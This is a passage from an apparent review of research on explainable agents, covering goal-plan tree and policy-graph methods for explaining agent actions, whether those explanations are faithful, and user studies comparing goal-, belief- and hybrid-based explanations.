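There are three goals above the action. Getting a staff card and getting coffee both offer a choice, so step 1 keeps only the desire for kitchen coffee. The action's precondition is that the agent has its own card, and since this was its first action, step 2 adds nothing else. Step 3 finds the same belief again, along with the belief that a staff card was available, which is the condition on kitchen coffee. Step 4 adds that Ann was not in her office. Step 5 adds two preferences, for its own card over a colleague's and for the kitchen over the shop. That makes six factors, or in English:

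> I wanted kitchen coffee. I had my own card, a staff card was available, and Ann was not in her office. I preferred my own card to a colleague's, and the kitchen to the shop.

The version in *Why Bad Coffee?* can also explain the preferences themselves. The designers label each option with its quality, cost and distance, and state which of these matters most, so the agent can explain that it chose the kitchen despite the poorer coffee because it was cheaper and closer. Its explanations can also include links to later steps ("I needed to pay in order to get coffee") and failed attempts. If Ann leaves for a meeting just before the agent arrives, the agent can explain its trip to the shop partly by its failure to get office coffee. In two surveys that Winikoff and colleagues describe, people tended to prefer explanations that included valuings, but links to later steps did not make explanations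 more popular.

### Adding a contrast

The full answer's six factors are a lot for a user who only wants to know why the agent did not borrow a card. Winikoff uses the question "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" to filter that answer. The algorithm finds the lowest goal in the tree that lies above both the action and its foil. This goal, "get a staff card" in the example, is the fork where the agent's choice led to one rather than the other.

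The filter removes desires and conditions that belong to goals above both actions, because they cannot explain why the agent did one and not the other. It also removes choices above the fork, but keeps the choice at the fork. Finally, it removes the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff reasons that someone who asks about this action was not surprised by the earlier ones, or they would have asked about those instead.

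| Factor in the full answer | After adding "instead of a colleague's" |
|---|---|
| Desire: to get kitchen coffee | Removed, because either card would serve this goal |
| Belief: the agent had its own card | Kept, because only this action requires it |
| Belief: a staff card was available | Removed, because it is a condition for using either card |
| Belief: Ann was not in her office | Removed, because it concerns the earlier choice of where to get coffee |
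| Valuing: its own card over a colleague's | Kept, because this was the choice at the fork |
| Valuing: the kitchen over the shop | Removed, because it also concerns where to get coffee |

Two factors remain: "I had my own card, and I preferred it to a colleague's."

The filter is less effective when the fork is higher in the tree. If the user asks why the agent got its card instead of going to Ann's office, the fork is "get coffee", at the top of the tree, and Winikoff's rules keep all six factors. Yet the agent could have answered that Ann was out, and its preference for one card over another is irrelevant to the office. The filter selects factors by their position in the tree, so it keeps every choice between the fork and the action, even one that is irrelevant to the foil.

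### When the user does not name the foil

People often have an alternative, or foil, in mind without stating it. When the foil is unstated, Winikoff's algorithm finds every valid foil, answers the question for each one, and combines the answers. It therefore removes a factor only if that factor is irrelevant to all of these foils.

A valid foil is an action that the agent could have taken instead of the one it took. A full check would require exploring every way events might have gone, so Winikoff uses a simpler test. The two actions must fall under different options of the same choice, and each must be a possible first action of its option. By this test, getting the agent's own card has three valid foils: getting a colleague's card, going to the office and going to the shop. The answers for the office and the shop each contain all six factors, so the combined answer for an unstated foil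 leaves none out. Going to the kitchen has no valid foil, because the plan leaves the agent no choice once it has a card.

A robot can narrow the possibilities by keeping track of what the user expects. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot asked to load cups from a table into the dishwasher. The robot goes to the dishwasher first because it can't open the door with its hands full. For each action, their algorithm keeps a list of the actions the user expects next. If the robot's next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list, so it does not explain the same sequence twice. It bases the explanation on the conditions on its current plans and the coming steps that will change those conditions. The list is a very simple mental model of the user, based on the assumption that people learn to expect a sequence after seeing it once.

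Conditions also have a history, which can be more useful to a user than the condition alone. Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, trace a failed condition back to the event that caused it to fail. In their example, a household robot orders beer online and its owner asks why it did not get one from the fridge. The method works as follows:

1. Find the plan that produced the order.
2. Find the plan that would have produced the foil. If there are several, take the one whose conditions are most like those of the real plan.
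3. List the conditions that the foil's plan required and the real plan did not.
4. Search the log for the last event before the decision that made each condition false.

The decisive condition is that there is beer in the fridge. According to the log, the robot believed this until it reached the fridge, when it removed the belief. The robot can therefore report when and how it ruled out the fridge. The method compares only two plans at one decision, so it can miss earlier causes, such as a choice that led the robot to the wrong fridge.

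### Agents without a goal tree

Many agents have no tree to search. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains an agent by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and often produces a neural network that turns situations into actions without listing any goals. In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) explain such agents using only observations of what they do.

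Their method first describes each situation in simple statements, such as "holding an onion" or "the pot is empty", which limits the number of possible states. Observers then count how often the agent takes each action in each state, and how often each action leads to each new state. The result is a policy graph, a network of states joined by actions and their probabilities. The method assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state.

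People then propose desires that the agent might have. A desire consists of a set of states and an action to perform in them, such as plugging in when the battery is low and the charger is within reach. The agent's intention to fulfil the desire is the probability that it will do so from its current state. This is a sum over all the paths that end with the desired action:

intention = sum over paths of (probability of the path × probability of the desired action at its end)

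An invented example uses the inspection robot from earlier. Observers watch it whenever its battery is low and sort its situation into three states: in the yard, beside the dock, and away on another job. The proposed desire is to plug in when beside the dock. They record that:

- In the yard, the robot heads for the dock 80% of the time and leaves on another job 20% of the time.
- When it heads for the dock, it gets there 90% of the time. Otherwise a parked van blocks its way and it remains in the yard.
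- Beside the dock, it plugs in 75% of the time and leaves on another job 25% of the time.
- Once it is away on another job, it never comes back to plug in.

The intention beside the dock is 0.75. In the yard, the direct path contributes 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.54. The robot may also be blocked once and then succeed, which adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.043, or be blocked twice, which adds about 0.003. The full sum is

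0.54 + 0.043 + 0.003 + … = 0.54 / (1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.587

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues' algorithm computes such sums by working backwards from the states where the agent can fulfil the desire. It stops following a path when that path's contribution becomes too small to matter.

The agent can now use the graph to answer a why-question by showing how an action changes its intention. If the robot heads for the dock, its average intention to charge afterwards is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.587 ≈ 0.734. This is higher than 0.587, so the answer is that the robot headed for the dock in order to charge. The answer to a how-question is a sequence of steps that leads to the goal. Users can also build a contrastive explanation by asking about two actions and comparing the answers.

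The user sets the threshold that an intention's value must reach for the agent to count as having it. The robot in the yard intends to charge at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.6, where the graph shows no purpose for its drive to the dock. A lower threshold explains more of the agent's behaviour but cites more purposes that the agent will not fulfil.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and serve soup together. In one state, an agent was holding a dish in front of a pot of finished soup, but its intention to serve was only 0.505. The graph suggested that the reason was its partner, which was standing near the dishes. If the partner picked up a dish, it often got stuck holding it and stopped cooking, so the first agent often left the serving to the partner. In another kitchen, an agent spent about 80% of its time waiting for onions,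 and the method found no purpose for the waiting. A person might say the agent was waiting in order to cook, but the method can only find purposes that someone has thought to test, and nobody had proposed a desire to wait.

The explanation depends just as much on what the observers record. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 830 short recordings of a self-driving car in city traffic. The researchers described the car's situation with eleven features, such as its speed and whether a pedestrian was ahead. The data did not include the colour of traffic lights, so they assumed that every light was red. A car that correctly drove through a green light would therefore seem to have little intention of stopping at lights.

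### Wanting and being able

Montese (2026) points out in *Explaining Agent Intentions* that an intention value reflects both what the agent tends to choose and what its surroundings allow. The inspection robot's intention of 0.587 is below 1 because it sometimes chooses other work. A second robot might always head for the dock and always plug in when it arrives, but run out of power on the way 41.3% of the time. Its intention would also be 0.587. An operator should change the first robot's priorities and the second robot's battery, but she can't tell from the intention value which change a robot needs.

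To fix this, Montese proposes calculating a second value, the potential intention, which is the highest intention the agent could reach if it chose every action with the desire in mind. For the first robot it is 1, since a robot that kept trying would eventually get past the van and could then always plug in. For the second it is still 0.587, because that robot already makes the best choices it can. Comparing the two values shows whether an agent is reluctant to pursue a desire or has difficulty fulfilling it. Montese describes this as work in progress. The method is also limited by the graph, which has no data on whether a route would have worked if the agent never tried it while people were observing.

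### Faithfulness

Winikoff's algorithm and Ex-Plan take their reasons from the plans and beliefs that the agent used to decide, so their explanations have the best chance of being faithful. If a broken gauge makes the inspection robot wrongly believe that its battery is low, an explanation drawn from its plans will include that belief. A policy graph, however, describes the world as the observers see it. If they record a full battery, the graph will show a robot that sometimes docks for no apparent reason.

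Even an explanation that software reads off a goal-plan tree can be unfaithful. Winikoff's rule for valuings assumes a preference whenever the agent passes over an available option. Kaptein's design, however, has the agent pick at random when several actions are possible. If a coffee agent worked that way, "I preferred the kitchen to the shop" would be false, because it had no preference. The problem doesn't arise if the designers specify the preferences in advance and the agent uses them to choose, as in *Why Bad Coffee?*

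Mistakes can also arise in the tree or when someone translates the factors into English. Winikoff translated the software's output by hand before testing his explanations on users. Two of those explanations cite a drone's task of guiding a rescuer, although the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies.

Other explanations are scripted in advance by a person. Kaptein's diabetes robot partly works this way, because its explanations are the exact phrases written in its tree, which resembles a treatment plan from healthcare professionals. In Kaptein's experiment, the robot described things it had supposedly done for a fictional Jimmy, so its explanations were not based on real decisions. Robb and colleagues also wrote their own explanations for videos of robot failures. Such experiments can show how people respond to a style, but not whether a working robot could produce that style truthfully.

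Policy graphs produce inferred explanations. Every probability comes from counted observations, but people supply the desires attributed to the agent. Two agents that behave identically get the same graph, even if one plans ahead and the other follows a fixed table of responses. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that attributing intentions to opaque agents can be dangerous, but defends the practice as useful. Montese questions whether reliable explanations of this kind are always possible for agents that contain language models. Language models can also write their own explanations.

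An inferred explanation can still be a good basis for prediction. If the inspection robot keeps behaving as it did while the observers were counting, it will charge in about 59% of cases, whether or not anything in its software amounts to a goal of charging. That estimate may be enough for an operator deciding whether to send someone to fetch the robot, but a technician who wants to stop it from driving away from the dock needs to know what in the software makes it leave.

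## Do users find goals, beliefs or restated actions more useful?

The fixed rules for deriving an explanation from a goal-plan tree produce several true answers to the same question, so their designers wanted to know which answer people would find most useful. They and later researchers ran surveys in which people chose, rated or ranked explanations of an agent's actions. These surveys all measured how useful or convincing an explanation seemed, but none tested whether readers understood the agent correctly.

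### Firefighters and a pancake cook

The earliest comparisons involved software agents that play firefighters in training games, where trainees need to learn why their expert colleagues act as they do. *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* (Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, 2010) describes a study with eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy. The instructors played a 20-minute scenario about a fire aboard a ship, then explained 12 of the characters' actions however they thought would help trainees. They then picked the most useful of four ready-made explanations for each action. These cited the goal directly above the action in a tree of goals and actions, the goal one level higher, or the beliefs at either level.

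*Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (Harbers, Van den Bosch and Meyer, 2010) also reports a companion study, in which 20 people unfamiliar with firefighting chose explanations for 16 actions by a leading firefighter at a house fire. Their options included the next step in the plan but not the higher-level belief. The table combines the two levels of goal and the two levels of belief.

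| Why the action is in the plan | Instructors choosing a goal | Instructors choosing a belief | Novices choosing a goal | Novices choosing a belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of several steps, all required, in any order | 83% | 17% | 41% | 50% |
| One of several steps in a fixed order | 72% | 28% | 57% | 34% |
| One of several options | – | – | 16% | 85% |
| Required only under a certain condition | – | – | 4% | 97% |

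Novices overwhelmingly chose beliefs when the agent had picked one option or acted only because a condition held. In these cases, the belief determined what the agent did. For example, a firefighter might fetch a ladder only when he believes someone is trapped upstairs. That belief explains why he fetched the ladder better than his goal of saving lives, which would explain almost anything he did. Beliefs are less helpful for routine steps because, as Harbers and colleagues note, they often concern only the agent's own progress, such as having finished the previous step.

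The instructors mostly chose goals. Harbers and colleagues suggest that novices need beliefs because they cannot work them out from the situation, while experts may forget that goals are easier for a trainee to infer. But the instructors judged only routine steps, for which novices also chose beliefs less often. Overall, novices chose a belief 64% of the time and instructors 25%. If the novices had judged the instructors' mix of actions, their share would have been about 38% (3/12 × 50% + 9/12 × 34%). Most of the gap therefore comes from which actions each group judged, and the rest could easily be due to the different fires and answer options or to having only eight instructors.

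Preferences also depended on the action in a study about cooking. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* (2010), Broekens, Harbers and colleagues showed 30 people explanations of 11 actions by a virtual cook making pancakes. They chose pancakes because almost anyone counts as an expert at making them. Each person saw only one type of explanation. Ten saw the parent goal, ten saw the belief that enabled the action, and ten saw the next goal or action. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for naturalness and usefulness. The table gives the average usefulness ratings for ten of the actions.

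| Why the action is in the plan | Parent goal | Belief | Next goal or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of several steps, all required, in any order | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| One of several options | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| One of several steps in a fixed order | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Naming the parent goal did slightly better on average, but the best rule depended on the action. Naming the next goal was the best choice for steps that could come in any order and one of the worst for other steps. In the cook's plan, the any-order steps made up one stage, which led to another. In an invented example, a cook cracks eggs before mixing the batter, and the explanation "I was about to mix the batter" tells a learner what the eggs are for.

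Even the best rules averaged close to 3, the midpoint of the 1-to-5 scale. When participants saw the cook's whole tree and marked the elements they would use in their own explanations, they picked 1.7 on average, often a goal and a belief together. Harbers and colleagues therefore recommended giving the belief and the goal directly above the action by default. They made an exception for choices between options, where the parent goal may only repeat the action and the goal above it is better.

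They also proposed adding background beliefs the agent always holds, which would enrich its explanations without changing its behaviour. This might raise ratings, but it would make the explanations somewhat less faithful, because a belief the agent always holds cannot have led it to choose one action over another.

### A phone assistant buys a bus ticket

Neither the firefighting nor the cooking explanations included valuings, which are an agent's preferences between options. Winikoff and Sidorenko tested valuings in 2023 with a story about SAM, an imaginary phone assistant. The user normally walks or cycles home, but one afternoon SAM buys a bus ticket without asking. The surprised user presses a "please explain" button.

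Seventy-four people, many of them students, rated five explanations and then ranked them. The longest explanation contained four elements:

- **Beliefs:** no bicycle was available, but money was.
- **Valuing:** the bus was faster than walking, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the user.
- **Link:** SAM needed to buy a ticket so that the user could take the bus.
- **Desire:** SAM wanted to allow the user to catch the bus.

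The other four explanations left some of these out. People liked the one with beliefs and a valuing best. The full version and the valuing alone came next, with no significant difference between them, and the beliefs alone and the beliefs with the desire came last. In Winikoff and Sidorenko's statistical model, including a valuing multiplied by about 11 the odds that people would prefer an explanation. Beliefs multiplied the odds by 2.3 and desires by 1.7, while a link cut them by 69%. These estimates are rough because there were only five explanations. Only one contained a link, and it was also the longest, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link.

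The valuing probably did so well because it was the only element that answered the user's question. The missing bicycle explains why SAM did not suggest cycling, but the user could still have walked. SAM's goal of letting the user catch the bus is obvious from the ticket.

Length made little difference by itself. The explanation that did best was longer than the valuing alone but shorter than the full version, which in turn did better than two shorter explanations that left out the valuing. Winikoff and Sidorenko take this as evidence against limiting an agent's explanations to a single goal or belief.

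### Combining a goal and a belief

*The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations* (Kopecka, Such and Luck, 2024) reports the most thorough test of the earlier advice to combine goals and beliefs. The researchers surveyed people in the UK about a domestic robot and compared belief, goal and hybrid (goal plus belief) explanations with a baseline that only restated the action. The final sample was 468 people, after the researchers excluded 44 who failed attention checks or gave the same answer to every question in a set.

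Each participant read descriptions of 28 actions, each on a separate page with one explanation. The researchers wrote an explanation in each of the four styles for every action. They divided the participants into four groups so that each person saw seven explanations in each style and, across the groups, every action appeared in every style. This prevented a style from getting higher ratings because it was paired with easier actions. Participants rated how useful each explanation was "in helping you understand the robot's action", from 1 to 7.

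One of the actions was "The robot prepared a meal." In the table, the belief wording comes from the survey and the others are invented to match. A person's score for a style is the sum of seven ratings, so it can range from 7 to 49.

| Style | Why did the robot prepare a meal? | Median score | Median score per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | It was close to a usual mealtime, and the robot wanted to feed the user. | 42 | 6.0 |
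| Belief | "It was close to a usual mealtime." | 38 | 5.4 |
| Goal | The robot wanted to feed the user. | 36 | 5.1 |
| Restated action | The robot prepared a meal. | 20 | 2.9 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between belief and goal explanations. Kopecka and colleagues had predicted this pattern and registered the prediction before collecting data. Hybrid explanations scored highest or tied for highest with 64% of participants. The largest difference by far was between giving some reason and giving none.

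The survey does not show why people preferred hybrids. Hybrids contain two pieces of information instead of one, and the survey did not include explanations that gave two beliefs or two goals. People might value the combination of a goal and a belief, or they might just want more detail. Adding a goal also doesn't always help. In the survey about SAM, beliefs with a desire did not rank significantly higher than beliefs alone, probably because the desire was easy to guess.

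People also seldom write hybrids. The navy instructors used a single element in 62 of their 88 explanations. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, 180 people wrote 1,800 explanations they would expect from a domestic robot, such as "The fridge was empty" or "To keep the plant healthy". Coders sorted these by the kind of reason given and counted 1,888 elements, so at most 88 of the explanations (5%) mixed different kinds. Writing a second reason takes much more effort than reading one, so the explanations people write may be a poor guide to the ones they want to read.

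### Why belief beats goal in the adjusted scores

Some people rate everything highly, so Kopecka and colleagues adjusted the scores by subtracting each person's score for restated actions from their scores for the other three styles. The adjusted medians were 20 for hybrid, 16 for belief and 14 for goal. All three differences were now significant, including the one between belief and goal.

The adjustment cannot have uncovered a preference for beliefs that generous raters had hidden, because subtracting the same number from two scores changes neither the difference between them nor their order. Suppose someone scores belief explanations 40, goal explanations 37 and restated actions 25. Subtracting 25 from the first two scores gives 15 and 12, and belief still leads by 3 points. The order matters because the researchers' test (the Friedman test) uses only the order of each person's scores.

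The first test included restated actions, so it had four styles and six pairs to compare, while the second left them out and had three styles and three pairs. The researchers applied the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when a test makes more comparisons. Each pair therefore needed a p-value below about 0.008 (0.05/6) in the first test and 0.017 (0.05/3) in the second. Ranking three styles also leaves less room for chance variation than ranking four. As a result, a small lead for belief can be statistically significant in the second test but not in the first.

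Belief explanations probably have a slight advantage over goal explanations, but it is too small to matter much to a designer. The medians differ by 2 points over seven ratings, or about 0.3 of a point per explanation on a seven-point scale. A hybrid explanation, which gives both the belief and the goal, beats a belief alone by about twice that much.

### Which users gave higher ratings

Kopecka and colleagues also asked participants about themselves and their view of the robot. People who saw the robot as rational gave higher ratings to belief, goal and hybrid explanations. The researchers had expected them to favour belief explanations, since beliefs suggest careful thought. People who saw the robot as more autonomous gave higher ratings to the two styles that include beliefs. Those with a positive attitude to the robot rated everything higher, including restated actions. How much participants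 enjoyed effortful thinking made no significant difference.

These effects were modest. Each step up the seven-point scale of perceived rationality was associated with a belief score 0.84 points higher, or 0.12 per explanation. Participants also described their view of the robot only after reading 28 of its explanations, so good explanations may have made it seem more rational, rather than the reverse.

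People who tend to explain events by the interaction between a person and their surroundings, rather than by the person's character, had higher scores for hybrid explanations, both adjusted and unadjusted. This makes sense because a hybrid covers both the robot and its circumstances.

People who felt anxious about the robot had lower adjusted scores for all three styles. Kopecka and colleagues suggest that they did not want to engage with the robot's reasoning. The figures point to something else. An adjusted score can be low because someone dislikes reasons or because they are unusually generous to restated actions. For belief explanations, each step up the anxiety scale changed the adjusted score by

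−0.343 (belief score) − 1.021 (restated-action score) = −1.364

Three quarters of the effect therefore came from higher ratings for restated actions. People who focus on the whole picture rather than on details also rated restated actions higher, which is almost entirely why their adjusted scores for beliefs and hybrids were lower. Neither group clearly disliked being given reasons.

### Does a useful explanation tell people something new?

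Harbers and colleagues' account of the novices suggests that people generally find an explanation useful when it tells them something they could not have inferred. This would explain why beliefs did well when the agent had a choice to make, and why SAM's valuing did better than its desire.

A survey by Wang and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. It described a kitchen robot doing surprising things, such as opening the dishwasher before it fetched the cups. Thirty-three people from universities each read at least three of the six scenarios and rated six explanations for each scenario from 1 to 5.

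| What the explanation contained | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

With the kitchen robot, stating the goal did hardly better than restating the action, presumably because the user had set the task and already knew the goal. In Kopecka and colleagues' survey about a domestic robot, nobody had told participants what the robot was trying to do, and goals did almost as well as beliefs. On a scale from 0 (the lowest possible rating) to 100 (the highest), goals scored about 69 for the domestic robot but only 15 for the kitchen robot. Restated actions scored 31 for the domestic robot and 13 for the kitchen robot.

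Some of that contrast may come from the format. Wang and colleagues' participants rated all six explanations of an action together, which makes an uninformative one look worse, while Kopecka and colleagues showed one explanation at a time. But format alone is unlikely to explain why goals lost so much more than restated actions did. Surprise also mattered, as the rule predicts. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale more than tripled the odds that a participant wanted any explanation.

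How informative an explanation is depends on what the user is wondering about. Winikoff (2026) showed 104 people a pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and asked whether they preferred full explanations or shorter contrastive ones. They preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. In one scenario where they preferred the full version, the contrastive explanation addressed why the robot flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants found this less useful because they had not been thinking about tossing the pancake.

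Other results fit the rule less well. If goals are easier to infer than beliefs, as Malle argues, they should have scored well below beliefs in Kopecka and colleagues' survey, since most people can guess why a robot cooks dinner. But the gap was tiny. Participants in the pancake study knew the recipe and could infer the cook's goals, but they still rated goals above beliefs, even for choices between options. They may have been thinking of what a student cook would need to hear, since the researchers had first asked them to explain the actions to one. Kaptein, who compared children and adults, also found that people already familiar with a task tended to prefer goals.

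The rule is a reasonable guide for designers, but none of these surveys tested it properly, because the researchers did not ask participants what they had inferred before reading the explanation. In a better test, participants would first write down what they think the robot's goal is and what it has detected, then rate explanations that give either the part they got right or the part they missed.

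Even an explanation that tells users something new can be false. If the robot had actually cooked because a user pressed the wrong button, people could rate the mealtime explanation just as highly and then wrongly expect dinner at the same time the next day.

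## Does the best style depend on who is listening?

In the survey by Kopecka and colleagues, explanations that gave both a goal and a belief did best on average, but 36% of participants gave their highest score to another style. If these preferences vary with age, training or culture, a robot could choose its style to suit each user.

### Children and their parents

Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017), in *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, tested whether children and adults prefer different explanations. They took the robot that helps children manage diabetes to a Dutch camp for children with the disease, where 19 children aged 8 to 11 and 19 parents heard it describe nine of its actions. For each action, the robot gave two explanations, one naming the goal and one naming the belief directly above the action in its goal tree. Participants had to choose the one that better helped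 them understand why the robot had acted.

Both groups mostly chose goals. The median child did so for six of the nine actions (67%) and the median parent for seven (78%). The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). The test statistic, U = 112.5, gives a better idea of its size. It counts the child-parent pairs in which the child chose more goals than the parent, with ties counting as half. There are 19 × 19 = 361 possible pairs, and

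1 − 112.5/361 ≈ 0.69

A randomly picked parent would therefore choose more goals than a randomly picked child about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups had the same preferences.

Kaptein suggests two reasons. First, according to research on adult learning, adults want to know what a lesson is for, while children assume it will be useful some day. The researchers had predicted their result partly on this basis. Second, understanding a robot's belief means taking its point of view, and children may be more eager to do that with a robot character. But adults are quicker to correct a wrong first guess about someone else's view, so this explanation works only if eagerness mattered more than skill. It also fits the experiment poorly, because the robot stated its beliefs and nobody had to work them out.

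The groups differed in more than age. The children had diabetes and the parents looked after them, so the parents may have cared more about what a robot was trying to achieve with a child. The forced choice also did not measure how strongly people felt. Someone who slightly preferred the goal all nine times would score 100%, and someone who wanted to hear both the goal and the belief had no way to say so.

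### Do newcomers want beliefs and experts want goals?

Everyone in the diabetes experiment knew the disease well. Kaptein links their preference for goal-based explanations to Harbers and colleagues' hypothesis that newcomers to a domain prefer explanations based on beliefs, while people who know it prefer ones based on goals. In the three earlier studies behind that hypothesis, novices mostly chose beliefs to explain a firefighter's actions, while navy firefighting instructors and people judging a virtual pancake cook leaned towards goals.

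There are sensible arguments for both the hypothesis and its opposite. An experienced fire officer who sees smoke under a door knows that the room behind it is on fire, and may only need to be told what her colleague intends to do. A newcomer needs to be told about the fire. But an expert can also often guess the goal from the action, and would then learn more from hearing which circumstance prompted it.

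None of these studies compared newcomers and experts on the same actions with the same explanations. The pancake and diabetes studies had no newcomers, and most of the gap between the two firefighting groups arose because they judged different kinds of action.

Evidence from household tasks counts against the hypothesis. Nearly everyone knows how to load a dishwasher, but participants in the survey by Wang and colleagues rated explanations that gave a kitchen robot's goals barely higher than those that restated its actions. Kopecka and colleagues' participants presumably knew household chores just as well, and they did not favour goals either. Kaptein proposes repeating the diabetes experiment with adults and children who know little about the disease. That would be a much fairer test because the actions and explanations would stay the same.

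### People with and without a background in AI

A user can know a robot's task well without knowing anything about its software. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues studied how a background in AI affects the way people interpret explanations (*The Who in Explainable AI*, 2021; later published as *The Who in XAI*, 2024). They recruited 96 undergraduates from an AI course at an American university and 53 online workers who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. On a five-point knowledge test, the students averaged 4.7 and the workers 0.9.

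Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots succeeding and failing. All three took exactly the same actions, chosen by the same software, which had learned by reinforcement learning. Only their commentary differed:

- One robot gave reasons in chatty English.
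- One announced each action, as in "I will move right".
- One displayed unlabelled numbers. These were Q-values, the software's estimates of how much reward each available action would eventually bring. The software picks the action with the highest value.

Participants then ranked the robots on five questions, with no ties allowed. In the table, "level" means that the rankings did not differ significantly.

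| What participants ranked | AI students | People without an AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the robot's ability | Reasons first, actions and numbers level | Reasons and actions level, numbers last |
| How understandable its explanations were | Reasons, then actions, then numbers | Reasons and actions level, numbers last |
| Intelligence | Reasons, then numbers, then actions | All three level |
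| Friendliness | Reasons, then actions, then numbers | Reasons, then actions, then numbers |
| Willingness to give it a second chance | Reasons first, actions and numbers level | Reasons and actions level, numbers last |

When Ehsan and colleagues compared the students and online workers directly, they found no significant difference in how highly the two groups ranked the robot that gave reasons. The students' preference for reasons looks much stronger in the table, but this may be partly because there were fewer workers, which makes their preferences harder to detect. The groups did differ on the other two robots. The workers' odds of ranking the action robot higher were about twice the students', while the students' odds of ranking the number robot higher were about twice the workers'. For understandability, the students' odds of ranking the number robot higher were almost nine times the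 workers' (1/0.114 ≈ 8.8).

Both groups read too much into the numbers. The students took them as a sign that an algorithm was at work, and some expected to use them for debugging even though they could not yet make sense of them. A few worked out that the highest number determined the next move. But the numbers, called Q-values, show only that the software rates one action above another, not why. Some of the online workers were impressed because the numbers were obscure, and one judged the robot intelligent "because I could not understand" its output.

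The workers also valued the bare announcements, which the researchers had meant as a neutral baseline. Hearing a robot state a move and then watching it make that move reassured them that it was working properly. The students were less impressed because they knew that a simple line of code could print such a message.

The same software controlled all three robots, so any difference people saw in their intelligence came from the commentary. The most popular commentary, which gave reasons, was also the least faithful, because a separate program wrote the reasons to resemble what a person might think while making the same moves, whereas the numbers were the values that determined each move. The reasons also included jokes, which participants enjoyed and which may have improved that robot's rankings on more than friendliness.

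### Thinking style and culture

*Preferences for AI Explanations Based on Cognitive Style and Socio-Cultural Factors* (2024), an earlier study by Kopecka, Such and Luck, examined how people's preference for explanations that cite goals or beliefs relates to their way of thinking and social background. It used scenarios about diabetes, firefighting, pancakes and shopping. Psychologists distinguish analytic thinking, which focuses on prominent objects and explains events by those objects' properties, from holistic thinking, which takes in the whole scene and explains events by how its parts interact. Holistic thinkers tended to prefer goals, and analytic thinkers tended to prefer beliefs. Preferences also varied with gender, religious belief, education level, some fields of study and political party.

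The link with thinking style is the reverse of what one might expect. Beliefs often describe the surroundings, which holistic thinkers attend to, while goals concern the actor. Kopecka and colleagues noted this puzzle in their later survey and measured two parts of holistic thinking to look into it. The figures below, calculated from their results, show how a one-step increase on each scale changed the goal score relative to the belief score:

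- attending to the whole scene: 0.212 − (−0.086) ≈ +0.30
- explaining events by interactions: −0.046 − 0.280 ≈ −0.33

Both changes are tiny on the survey's 7-to-49 scale, and they go in opposite directions. None of the four estimates behind them was statistically significant. The later survey gives little support to the idea that holistic thinkers want explanations that cite goals and analytic thinkers want ones that cite beliefs.

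That survey covered only people in the UK, and differences between countries could be larger. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024) collects psychological findings that suggest this. Some non-Western cultures lack concepts comparable to "belief" or "desire", and people in some non-Western cultures are more likely to explain behaviour by the situation or social rules than by a person's inner states. In one study, Koreans wanted more contextual information than Americans did when explaining behaviour. For such users, "the ramp was blocked" might be a more natural explanation than "I judged that the ramp was blocked".

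Those findings mostly concern how people explain other people, so experiments would have to test whether they also apply to robots. Few researchers seem to have considered the issue. AIhub's *Understanding AI outputs* (2024), a summary of the review by its authors, reports that 93.7% of the studies reviewed showed no awareness of cultural variation that could affect people's preferences.

### Does adapting the style pay?

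A difference between two groups is a reason to adapt explanations only if the groups have different favourite styles. Parents at the diabetes camp liked explanations that gave goals more than the children did, but the children liked them too. A robot that always gave the goal would match the median child's choice for six of the nine actions, while one that switched to beliefs for children would match only three. In Ehsan and colleagues' experiment, neither group significantly preferred another robot to the one that gave reasons. Where some users want goals and others want beliefs, a robot can often give both.

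Two master's theses from Delft University of Technology tested adaptation in a simulated search and rescue mission, where a person and a software agent work together to save survivors. Kap (2022), in *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, adapted explanations to the person's role as team leader. He first used a questionnaire to find the best-ranked styles for different situations. Then 46 people led a mission, some with an agent that used those styles and the others with an agent that chose styles at random.

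Leaders with the adapted agent trusted it more, were more satisfied with its explanations, and rated it as easier to understand and more aware of them as users. They did not do significantly better on team performance or situation awareness (how well someone knows what is happening around them). The adapted explanations may have been more pleasant but no more useful, but the experiment was too small to be sure. With 23 people in each of two groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

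The gains in trust and satisfaction may not have come from matching the leader's role. Everyone in the experiment was a leader, so the same styles might have suited any team member. The other agent was also easy to beat because it chose styles at random. An agent that always used the most popular style would be a tougher comparison.

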